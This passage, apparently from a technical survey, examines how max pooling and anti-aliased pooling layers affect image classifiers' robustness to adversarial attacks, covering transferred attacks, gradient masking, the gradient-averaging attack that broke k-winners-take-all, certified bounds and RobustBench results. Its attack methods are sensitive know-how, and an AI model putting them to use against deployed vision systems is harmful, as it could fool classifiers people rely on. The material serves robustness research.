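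### Smoothing the maximum in transferred attacks

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, replaced the derivative of max pooling and measured the effect on transferred attacks, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another whose weights are unknown. They suspected that the zeros ReLU and max pooling introduce into the gradient weaken these attacks.

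Their substitute spreads the gradient over the window according to the size of the values:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{t z_i}}{\sum_j e^{t z_j}} .$$

With $t=0$, every value gets the same share, as in average pooling. As $t$ grows, the largest value's share approaches 1, as in ordinary max pooling. For the window 0.50, 0.48, 0.20 and 0.10, $t=10$ gives shares of 0.53, 0.43, 0.03 and 0.01. All four shares are now above zero, so a single FGSM step lowers all four values, and therefore the maximum, by 0.1.

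Wang and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 8/255 on a ResNet-50 and tested them on nine other networks, using 5,000 ImageNet images. They also smoothed the derivative of ReLU in the later layers. The table shows average success rates (%) for PGD and for a version with momentum, which combines the gradients of successive steps.

| Derivatives smoothed | PGD | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
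| None | 17.6 | 26.9 |
| Max pooling | 21.7 | 34.4 |
| ReLU | 31.0 | 40.1 |
| Both | 37.1 | 47.0 |

On ResNet-50, smoothing only max pooling raised the success rate of PGD by 4 points, and by nearly 8 with momentum, although the network has just one max pooling layer. On VGG-19, which shrinks its feature maps only by max pooling, smoothing both max pooling and ReLU raised the success rate of PGD from 14% to 29%. An older method that changes only the derivative of ReLU reached 15%. This suggests that max pooling matters more in VGG-19, but the two methods also treat ReLU differently.

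The zeros in the max pooling derivative contain useful information about which values matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced a random 30% of them with ones, the average attack success rate rose from about 27% to 31%, but when they replaced all of them, it fell back to 26%. An attacker therefore benefits from including values that could plausibly become the maximum, but not from treating all values alike.

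They also measured how much the loss rises after a small step along the gradient, divided by a constant that sets the step size. The result was 241 with their smoothed derivatives and 149 with the ordinary ones. But the measure doesn't correct for the length of the gradient, so part of the difference may come from taking a longer step. It also combines the effects of the changes to ReLU and max pooling.

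These experiments show that attacks crafted on a network transfer less well to other networks when it uses max pooling, but not that direct attacks on the network fail. A perturbation that relies less on the source network's peculiarities can transfer better without being more effective against that network. The experiments do provide a tool for testing max-pooled networks directly, but none of the studies that compare pooling methods has used it.

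### A harder selection layer that failed

A related layer, k-winners-take-all, shows how badly gradient attacks can overestimate robustness. It replaces ReLU, keeping the $k$ largest values across a whole layer and setting the rest to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) presents it as a defence because it disrupts gradients. The paper argues that a small change in which values are kept in an early layer can completely reorganise the later layers, and that there was no known smooth approximation an attacker could use in the backward pass.

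A ResNet-18 with this layer had a reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, of 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first attacked the released networks using PGD with 400 steps, ten times as many as in one of the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial perturbations only by chance. When they plotted the network's scores along a random direction, they found short plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even though the largest change to the input was 0.1%. The gradient was valid on each plateau but gave no useful information about the scores beyond the next jump.

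They therefore averaged the gradient over $M=20{,}000$ randomly perturbed copies of the image. Apart from a constant factor, their estimate was

$$\hat g(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_xL(x+\delta_j),$$

where each $\delta_j$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps along this average, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The layer had made adversarial training useless, because the attack used during training was too weak to find the perturbations that the network needed to learn from.

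The original tests included a transferred attack, which seemed to rule out gradient masking because it didn't use the defended network's gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) criticises that attack as weak and not adapted to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues add that transferred attacks depend on a close match between the two networks and usually succeed less than half the time, so they generally can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

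Like k-winners-take-all, max pooling selects the largest values, but its output doesn't jump suddenly. With $k=1$, k-winners-take-all turns 0.50, 0.48, 0.20, 0.10 into 0.50, 0, 0, 0. If the first value falls to 0.47, the output becomes 0, 0.48, 0, 0, so a change of 0.03 moves two outputs by about half a unit each. The output of max pooling only falls from 0.50 to 0.48, although its gradient does change abruptly when a different value becomes the largest. The failure of k-winners-take-all is therefore a reason to test max pooling properly, but it isn't evidence that max pooling would fail in the same way.

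Averaging the gradient over noise would also fix the nearly tied window. If each value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the 0.48 ends up larger than the 0.50 about 32% of the time. The averaged gradient then gives these two values weights of about 0.32 and 0.68, so a single step lowers both.

### Sparse gradients and successful training

Luu and Luu ran the most direct recent test of max pooling's effect on gradients, using spiking networks. Max pooling gave higher accuracy under PGD than average pooling. In their 18-layer network, 38% of the gradient entries at the max pooling operations were zero, and switching to average pooling removed these zeros. Luu and Luu take the gradients' stable lengths as evidence against gradient masking.

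Stable gradient lengths don't rule out a hidden gradient, because a gradient of normal length can still point in a direction that is useful only over a tiny distance, as k-winners-take-all shows. The attack results are mixed. For the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with max pooling, switching from FGSM to seven-step PGD lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 34.3%, so the network doesn't show the first warning sign. With average pooling, accuracy fell further, from 45.7% to 25.7%.

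Extra steps helped the attacker less against max pooling, but they should have helped more if the main problem were that a single step misses the second-largest value. Either the max-pooled network really was more robust, or PGD also got stuck. A gradient-free attack could have distinguished these explanations, but the study didn't include one. Luu and Luu say conventional gradient attacks become ineffective against spiking networks with very sparse gradients, and they call for stronger attacks on such networks.

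Training and attacks use different gradients, so the fact that max-pooled networks train well doesn't show that their gradients are useful to an attacker. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over many images. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn from the position with the largest activation in each window even if the other three contribute nothing. An attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels of one image, usually after training has finished and the network already classifies that image with high confidence.

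Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in networks that had no defence. They trained a small convolutional network, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-20 to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The networks reached high accuracy, but PGD and two related attacks failed on some images even with unlimited perturbations. The attacks failed because, for numerical reasons, the software computed gradients of exactly zero in the backward pass.

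The gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. In a two-class network using 32-bit numbers, that probability rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's score leads by about 17, so the computed gradient is zero. Mahmood and colleagues avoided this by using a loss based on the difference between the two scores, which doesn't level off. Their study shows that good training results don't guarantee that a gradient attack will work, but it didn't compare pooling methods, and the masking didn't depend on max pooling.

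### Proofs that need no attack

A proof can avoid these problems because it covers every perturbation within a budget, including those no attack has found. A certified bound is a perturbation size within which the classification of a given image provably cannot change. It gives a lower limit on the network's true robustness at that image, while the smallest successful perturbation found by an attack gives an upper limit. Finding the exact value is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, so most tools compute a bound that is valid but smaller than the exact value.

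The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If each value $z_i$ in a window lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, then

$$\max_i l_i\;\le\;\max_i z_i\;\le\;\max_i u_i .$$

If the values in a pooling window can vary independently, their maximum can reach both ends of its interval, so the interval is exact. For example, if the values are 0.50, 0.48, 0.20 and 0.10, and each can move by up to 0.05 in either direction, the maximum lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

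The values in a network are rarely independent. In the three-pixel example, if only the middle pixel can change, by at most 0.05, the second feature rises by as much as the first falls, so their maximum can't drop below 0.49. Interval bounds still give 0.45 to 0.55 because they treat the two features as independent. The bounds are even looser for average pooling. The two changes cancel, so the mean is always 0.49, but the interval bounds are 0.44 to 0.54.

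Linear relaxation keeps track of such connections. For every value in the network, the tool calculates an upper and a lower bound that are linear functions of the input. Average pooling is linear, so it adds no error, and in the example the tool finds the exact mean of 0.49. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) uses the same property to rewrite average pooling as a fully connected layer.

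A maximum is linear only while the same value stays the largest. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, present a tool called MaxLin with new linear bounds for the other cases. Let $z_i$ be the value with the highest upper limit and $z_j$ the one with the second highest. If $l_i\ge u_j$, no other value can overtake $z_i$, so the maximum is exactly $z_i$. Otherwise the upper bound is

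$$\max_m z_m\;\le\;\frac{u_i-u_j}{u_i-l_i}\,(z_i-l_i)+u_j ,$$

and the lower bound is the single value whose interval has the highest midpoint.

In the example window, the bounds are exact as long as each value can change by no more than 0.01, half the gap between the top two. If each value can change by up to 0.05, the top two values range from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.43 to 0.53, so their intervals overlap. The upper bound becomes $0.2(z_1-0.45)+0.53$, which gives 0.54 at the original values, although the maximum is 0.50. Later layers can multiply this 0.04 error and add it to errors from other windows, until the tool can no longer prove that the correct class has the highest score. A window whose top two values are 0.9 and 0.3 causes no such error until the changes exceed 0.3.

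MaxLin finds a certified bound by trying a perturbation size and calculating limits for each class score. If the correct class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score, MaxLin tries a larger size. Otherwise, it tries a smaller one. Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with four earlier tools on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

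| Earlier tool | Largest gain in the certified bound |
|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 110.60% |
| DeepPoly | 62.17% |
| Ti-Lin | 49.26% |
| 3DCertify | 39.94% |

MaxLin was also up to 5.13 times as fast as 3DCertify. Ti-Lin uses the tightest linear bounds for a maximum considered on its own, but the best bound for one layer can be worse once the tool combines it with the layer before. MaxLin instead chooses an upper bound that is tightest for ReLU and max pooling together, assuming a standard upper bound for ReLU.

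A gain of 110.60% would raise a certified bound of 0.010 to about 0.021. The network is the same, so its robustness hasn't changed. The older tool had proved less than half of the bound that was provable. A max-pooled network can therefore have a smaller certified bound than an average-pooled one without being easier to attack.

Max pooling still takes extra work in more recent methods. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) has to rewrite each max pooling layer in terms of ReLU before it can analyse a digit classifier. Average pooling would need no special treatment, which makes it easier to analyse but gives no reason to expect it to resist attacks better.

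The difficulty also depends on the method of proof. A certificate that multiplies the gains of successive layers can use a gain of 1 for max pooling under an ℓ∞ budget, whether or not the intervals overlap. Such certificates don't need a special approximation for max pooling, though they are often loose for other reasons.

Exact verification would allow a fair comparison between pooling methods, though it is practical only for small networks. Marabou, one of the tools that Xiao and colleagues describe, can give exact answers for ReLU networks with max pooling. MaxLin's experiments compare verification tools on the same networks rather than max pooling with its alternatives. Researchers could test the effect of pooling directly by training small networks that differ only in their pooling, then calculating the exact size of the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image in a shared set.

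## How networks with anti-aliased pooling perform under attack

If subsampling makes networks easy to attack, removing fine detail before subsampling should make them harder to attack. Several pooling operations do this, some by blurring the feature map and others by removing its high frequencies entirely. Most tests use networks that downsample with strided convolution, so they provide more evidence about the effect of aliasing than about the effect of taking the maximum.

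### How the designs remove fine detail

BlurPool, which Zhang introduced in 2019, is a fixed blur followed by subsampling. The version for max pooling layers, MaxBlurPool, has three steps:

1. Take the maximum of each window at stride 1.
2. Blur the result with fixed weights, such as (1, 2, 1)/4 in each direction.
3. Keep every second value in each direction.

For a strided convolution, the network runs the convolution at stride 1, applies ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples. Zhang also tried blurring before the maximum. With a seven-value blur, this lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6% and consistency under shifts from 98.8% to 98.6%. But the best order for shifts may not be the best under attack. In the earlier example of a flat row with an alternating perturbation, only blurring before the maximum removed the perturbation.

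Adaptive BlurPool, a 2020 design by Zou, Xiao, Yu and Lee, learns its blur weights and lets them vary between positions and channels, so it can blur one part of an image strongly and leave another sharp.

Wavelet pooling splits a feature map into four maps of half the height and width, one coarse and three with fine detail, and keeps only the coarse one. With the simplest wavelet, Haar, each value in the coarse map is the mean of a 2×2 window times a constant, so the operation is almost the same as average pooling.

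Grabinski and colleagues designed FrequencyLowCut pooling, or FLC pooling, to remove aliasing completely:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of the feature map.
2. Rearrange the result so that the slowest waves are in the centre.
3. Crop it to the central half in each direction, which discards the waves that are too fast for the smaller map.
4. Transform what remains back into a feature map.

An 8×8 map has 64 Fourier coefficients. The crop keeps 16 of them, which become a 4×4 map. It has no weights to learn or settings to choose.

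Such a sharp cut-off causes ripples next to edges. To reduce them, Grabinski and colleagues developed a successor called ASAP, for aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling. It multiplies the coefficients by a Hamming window before the crop. In one dimension, the coefficient at position $n$ of $N$ gets the weight

$$H(n)=\frac{25}{46}-\frac{21}{46}\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\Big).$$

The weight is 1 for the lowest frequency, at the centre of the crop, and falls to about 0.54 at the edges. ASAP also alternates between transforming rows first and columns first, because numerical errors from repeated transforms had gradually shifted the image.

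The table compares the filters on the two waves from the earlier aliasing example, giving the share of each wave's strength that remains. A filter should keep the slow wave and remove the fast one, which would otherwise alias into a copy of the slow wave.

| Filter before subsampling | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Haar wavelet | 92% | 38% |
| BlurPool, three values | 85% | 15% |
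| BlurPool, seven values | 62% | 0.3% |
| FLC | 100% | 0% |
| ASAP | 87% | 0% |

A stronger blur removes more of the fast wave but also weakens the slow one. FLC avoids this trade-off.

Of these designs, only Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's treats the maximum itself as a source of aliasing, so it blurs both before and after the stride-1 maximum. It also doubles the map's size before the first blur so that the blur destroys less detail. The blur filters are three to seven values long, depending on the map's height.

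### Robustness after ordinary training

Without adversarial training, FLC pooling makes little difference. Grabinski and colleagues compared it with strided convolution in a PreAct-ResNet-18, a ResNet that applies ReLU before each convolution rather than after. The figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
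| Strided convolution | 95.08 | 34.08 | 7.15 | 6.68 |
| FLC | 94.66 | 34.65 | 10.00 | 11.27 |

A perturbation budget of 1/255 allows only the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, so a network that misclassifies 90% of images within that budget is not robust in any practical sense.

ASAP's ImageNet results look much better under a weak attack than under a strong one. Grabinski and colleagues attacked several architectures with a budget of 1/255, using FGSM and APGD (AutoAttack's version of PGD).

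| Network | Attack | Standard | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 21.20 | 35.21 | 36.44 |
| ResNet-18 | APGD | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 36.00 | 59.05 | 57.72 |
| ResNet-50 | APGD | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-101 | FGSM | 38.66 | 58.49 | 59.56 |
| ResNet-101 | APGD | 0.04 | 1.26 | 1.32 |

FLC and ASAP raise accuracy under FGSM by 14 to 23 points, but under APGD no network in the table exceeds 1.4%. The researchers used published weights for the standard networks but trained the others themselves, so differences in training may account for part of the gain under FGSM.

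The CIFAR-10 comparison covered four architectures, each trained with five random seeds. Under APGD, ASAP was more accurate than standard downsampling in three of them, by 1.9 to 2.7 points, and less accurate in the PreAct-ResNet-18, by 0.8 points. FLC was more accurate than standard downsampling in two and less accurate in two. All these undefended networks kept between 66% and 78% accuracy under the attack, far above the 7.15% in the earlier test. Either the attack was much milder, or label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme confidence, made the gradient less useful to the attack. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about adversarial robustness.

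ASAP helped more with corruptions not designed to fool the network, such as bad weather or poor camera quality. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 40.8% to 50.8%.

### Anti-aliasing in a network with max pooling

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's tests on VGG-11 are the most relevant to max pooling, because VGG networks shrink their feature maps only by max pooling. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget. In one variant, they blurred the image first and left the network unchanged.

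| Network | Variant | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Ordinary | 86.5 | 30.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| VGG-11 | Blurred image | 81.6 | 39.9 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| VGG-11 | Anti-aliased | 83.1 | 54.8 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| VGG-11 | Adversarially trained | 75.4 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Blurred image | 90.8 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
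| ResNet-50 | Anti-aliased | 87.4 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | 83.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 42.1 |

Anti-aliasing raised VGG-11's robust accuracy by 24 points at a perturbation size of 2/255 and lowered its clean accuracy by about three points. The benefit almost disappeared at 8/255, where adversarial training still gave 29.9% robust accuracy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also blurred around every ReLU and shifted it, so the gain can't be credited to the blurred max pooling alone. On VGG-11, blurring without the shift gave about the same robustness as blurring with it, while ResNet-50 needed both. The blurred ReLU and the blurred max pooling may each have contributed to the VGG-11 result, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

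Some of the gain may also come from ignoring fine detail in general. Blurring the image without changing the pooling gave VGG-11 nine of the 24 points at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, though, blurring the image didn't help, and the full treatment raised VGG-11's accuracy at 2/255 from 4.2% to 14.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 55.0% to 39.5%.

The researchers divided each network into five blocks and applied anti-aliasing to them one after another. In all but one case, anti-aliasing the first two or three blocks gave nearly the full benefit.

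### Catastrophic overfitting

FLC pooling has its largest effect in one-step adversarial training, where networks can suffer catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training measures the loss only after a single long step from the image, so the network can lower the loss at that point and leave it high at shorter distances. For example, if the loss along the gradient direction is low at 8/255 but high at 3/255, an FGSM step of 8/255 misses the high-loss region, while PGD, with steps of 2/255, can land in it. The network then classifies the perturbed training images correctly, and training on them no longer improves its robustness.

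Grabinski and colleagues' collapsed PreAct-ResNet-18 scored only 53.10% under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, one eighth of the budget used in training.

A common remedy is early stopping. After each pass through the training data, the trainer runs a multi-step attack on a small sample and stops training if accuracy falls below a threshold. This takes extra time and requires choosing a threshold. Other remedies adjust the step length for each image or penalise abrupt changes in the gradient.

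Grabinski and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 and a Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has more channels per layer, on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at 8/255. The table shows accuracies in percent. The AutoAttack evaluation also used 8/255.

| Downsampling | PreAct clean | PreAct FGSM | PreAct AutoAttack | Wide clean | Wide AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.00 | 86.67 | 0.09 |
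| Strided convolution, early stopping | 82.88 | 61.71 | 3.76 | 82.29 | 28.54 |
| BlurPool | 86.24 | 78.36 | 0.06 | 91.40 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive BlurPool | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.00 | 91.10 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02 | 64.16 | 5.92 | 92.19 | 0.00 |
| FLC | 84.81 | 58.25 | 36.69 | 84.93 | 38.37 |

FLC is the only operation that keeps substantial robust accuracy on both networks without early stopping. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain this result, since the PreAct network with FLC was 38.41% accurate under PGD, less than two points higher than under AutoAttack.

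The experiment tests the effect of subsampling, not of taking the maximum. The baseline shrinks its feature maps by strided convolution, and FLC replaces the step that discards values. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether max pooling would cause the same collapse, prevent it or make no difference.

### How much of the gain comes from avoiding collapse

FLC's advantage is much smaller when the other networks don't collapse. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, all the PreAct networks remained partly robust after FGSM training.

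| Downsampling, CIFAR-100 | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 51.92 | 11.13 | 25.67 |
| BlurPool | 52.68 | 12.43 | 26.79 |
| Adaptive BlurPool | 52.08 | 6.05 | 11.32 |
| Wavelet pooling | 55.08 | 13.76 | 27.51 |
| FLC | 54.66 | 15.40 | 26.30 |

FLC beats strided convolution by about four points under the ℓ∞ budget but by less than one under the ℓ2 budget, where BlurPool and wavelet pooling both do slightly better than FLC.

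On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10, most networks collapsed again. PGD accuracy was 36.28% with FLC and 27.55% with early stopping, but below 2% for every other network. The AutoAttack results are hard to trust because FLC scored 49.61%, higher than under PGD, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack is better suited to the CIFAR datasets.

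Collapse also varies from run to run. For the ASAP paper, Grabinski and colleagues trained three architectures with FGSM on CIFAR-10, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each architecture's accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Standard | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14 ± 14.88 | 32.23 ± 0.68 | 32.65 ± 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.36 ± 16.35 | 29.69 ± 11.81 | 37.62 ± 0.24 |
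| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.52 ± 0.35 | 33.15 ± 0.19 | 33.20 ± 0.14 |

The standard PreAct-ResNet-18 didn't collapse in this experiment, although the same type of network had fallen to 0.16% accuracy under PGD in the earlier one, which used very similar settings. Without the collapse, FLC's lead was 0.6 points.

Each large spread probably comes from one failed run. For the standard ResNet-18, a mean of 21.14 and a standard deviation of 14.88 would fit two runs at about 30% and one near zero. If so, the successful runs were within a few points of FLC. The FLC figures for the Wide-ResNet would fit two runs in the high thirties and one at about 15%, so FLC may not always prevent collapse either. ASAP was stable on all three architectures, but three runs are too few to show how reliable it is.

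Better one-step training can also avoid collapse without changing the downsampling. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published classifiers by robust accuracy and includes two PreAct-ResNet-18 networks from 2020 trained with improved one-step methods. They reach 43.21% and 43.93% under AutoAttack at 8/255, both above FLC's 36.69%. The baselines in the FLC experiment therefore understate what ordinary strided convolution can achieve with fast training.

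On ImageNet, FLC improved clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy. A ResNet-50 with FLC, trained using FGSM with a budget of 4/255, reached 63.52% clean accuracy and 27.29% robust accuracy, compared with 55.62% and 26.24% for an earlier ResNet-50 trained with a fast one-step method. The FLC network therefore kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack.

### Why FLC might succeed where BlurPool fails

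Grabinski and colleagues argue that BlurPool fails because it only reduces aliasing. An ideal Gaussian blur weakens high frequencies without removing them entirely, and practical blur filters are small, usually no more than 7×7. FLC sets these frequencies to zero. On this account, even a little aliasing can make FGSM training fail.

Their ablation is evidence against this explanation. They added a second path that used ordinary subsampling and summed its result with the output of FLC, which brought aliasing back into the network. PGD accuracy barely changed, from 38.41% to 38.30%. When the second path carried only the high frequencies, accuracy was 38.02%. The researchers ran this test to see whether FLC discarded useful detail, but it also shows that a network with aliasing can avoid collapse.

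The unfiltered path probably restored a fair amount of aliasing. In the two-wave example, the slow wave passes through both paths and doubles in strength, while the fast wave passes only through the unfiltered one, so the false wave is half as strong as the true one. With the three-value BlurPool it is only about a sixth as strong, yet the network with BlurPool collapsed. The ablation isn't decisive, because the two-path network may have learned to remove fast waves from the map before the unfiltered path, but it doesn't fit the idea that all aliasing must be removed.

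Among the other designs, robustness doesn't closely follow aliasing either. On the PreAct network, wavelet pooling kept more robust accuracy than BlurPool, even with the Haar wavelet, which let through more aliasing than BlurPool did.

Better shift invariance doesn't explain the result. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, consistency under shifts was 86.48% for the baseline, 86.19% with BlurPool, 91.47% with adaptive BlurPool and 94.46% with FLC. Adaptive BlurPool raised consistency by five points but still gave no robustness after FGSM training. BlurPool didn't improve consistency, which suggests that it may have had little effect in these networks. Grabinski and colleagues assume that it works better on images larger than CIFAR-10's 32×32 pixels.

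Resistance to random noise is also an unlikely explanation. Kim and colleagues prove that the noise energy left by a suitable blur falls with the square of the filter's width. BlurPool's (1, 2, 1)/4 blur, applied in both directions, leaves 14% of the energy of independent pixel noise. FLC leaves 25% because it keeps a quarter of the frequencies at full strength. BlurPool therefore removes more random noise than FLC but still fails against attacks.

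FLC also differs from BlurPool because cropping the Fourier transform is equivalent to taking a weighted sum over the entire feature map, with some negative weights, whereas a blur covers only a few neighbouring values. This wider reach could itself smooth the loss during FGSM training, and the experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of removing aliasing. Chance is another possible explanation, since later runs showed that the same architecture can collapse in one experiment and not in another.

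AutoAttack's perturbations contained fine patterns when it attacked the collapsed baseline but affected the image's broad structure when it attacked the FLC network, as the aliasing account predicts. However, successful adversarial training also makes perturbations coarser on CIFAR-10, so the change could be a result of avoiding collapse rather than its cause.

### Multi-step adversarial training

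Multi-step adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy than FGSM training with FLC pooling, but takes longer. Grabinski and colleagues compared several methods on a PreAct-ResNet-18, including TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

| Training | Seconds per pass | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, early stopping | 27.3 | 82.88 | 11.82 |
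| FGSM with FLC | 34.5 | 84.81 | 38.41 |
| PGD | 115.4 | 83.11 | 40.35 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 179.4 | 82.61 | 49.43 |
| TRADES | 219.4 | 81.49 | 46.91 |

The paper labels the last column as AutoAttack accuracy, but its two FGSM figures match the PGD results elsewhere in the paper, so the others may be PGD results too. FLC comes within two points of PGD training in less than a third of the time, but the best multi-step methods score 8 to 11 points higher than FLC with ordinary downsampling.

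The more informative test is whether anti-aliasing improves on multi-step training alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used PGD to train networks with and without anti-aliasing in the first two blocks. The table gives accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and at their largest ℓ2 budget, which is nominally 8 and hard to compare with the usual 0.5.

| Network and data | ℓ∞, ordinary | ℓ∞, anti-aliased | ℓ2, ordinary | ℓ2, anti-aliased |
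|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 29.90 | 28.90 | 33.74 | 37.07 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 42.08 | 39.50 | 22.28 | 38.29 |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 9.51 | 7.92 | 20.61 | 33.62 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 18.75 | 15.48 | 26.29 | 47.10 |

Anti-aliasing lowers accuracy by 1 to 3.3 points under ℓ∞ attacks but raises it by 3 to 21 points under ℓ2 attacks. We would expect this from blurring in general, because an attack can change one output of a (1, 2, 1)/4 blur by the full ℓ∞ budget but by at most about 0.61 of the ℓ2 budget.

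The ℓ2 gains should be tested with stronger attacks. On TinyImageNet, the one-step ℓ2 attack left the anti-aliased VGG-11 with 43.0%, 42.3% and 41.0% accuracy at budgets of 2, 4 and 8. Such a small drop over a fourfold increase in budget may mean that the attack was following a poor gradient. PGD was more effective, lowering accuracy from 41.5% to 33.6%, but the study used neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking isn't a concern because the changes are differentiable and the network trains well, but the ballot classifiers showed that a network can train well without giving an attacker a useful gradient.

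### Downsampling in the strongest robust classifiers

The leading networks on *RobustBench* use neither max pooling nor a dedicated anti-aliasing layer. The table lists the top network in each category and the best ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, from a copy of the leaderboard saved in early 2026. The accuracies are from Croce and colleagues.

| Data and budget | Network | Robust accuracy | How it shrinks its maps |
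|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | Strided convolution |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97 | Strided convolution |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | Strided convolution |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.68 | Patch merging |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | Strided convolution |

Swin-L is a vision transformer that compares patches within local windows. Its patch merging joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and multiplies them by learned weights, much like a 2×2 convolution with stride 2. All the networks in the table end with global average pooling.

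These architectures were still the reference points in late 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L among its main robust ImageNet models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models in four *RobustBench* categories and found none newer than 2024.

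The networks at the top of Bunzel's ranking are slightly different and use *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of each feature around its mean in an adversarially trained network. Like max pooling, this makes part of the network ignore small changes. Bunzel reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% for the modified WideResNet-94-16, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10% in *RobustBench*, below the leading unmodified network. For Swin-L with the same modification, the figures are 62.12% and 58.92%. The lower numbers probably come from stronger attacks, since *RobustBench* accepts outside evaluations and is meant to show the best known estimate for each network.

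The ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 entries, whose designs normally include one max pooling layer, are further down the ImageNet ranking, with scores from 26.24% to 40.60%. Their lower scores aren't evidence that max pooling harmed them, because most are older than the leaders and all are smaller. Training alone can make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-18 entries share the same basic architecture but range from 43.21% to 58.50%, and the best one used a large amount of generated training data.

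The leaderboard also doesn't isolate the effect of the first downsampling step. Some ConvNeXt entries use a stack of smaller convolutions at the input instead of the usual 4×4 convolution with stride 4. The medium-sized version has 56.14% robust accuracy with the stack and 55.82% without it, while the large version has 57.70% with it and 58.48% without it. Different teams trained the two kinds, so these small differences could come from how they were trained.

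Controlled studies have mostly examined other parts of the architecture. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) compares the arrangement of layers within a block, kernel size, activation function, depth and width. The resulting network reached 61.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 147 million parameters, compared with 60.07% for a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million. The stride experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to testing downsampling because it varied where an adversarially trained ResNet-18 shrinks its feature maps, but every version used strided convolution.
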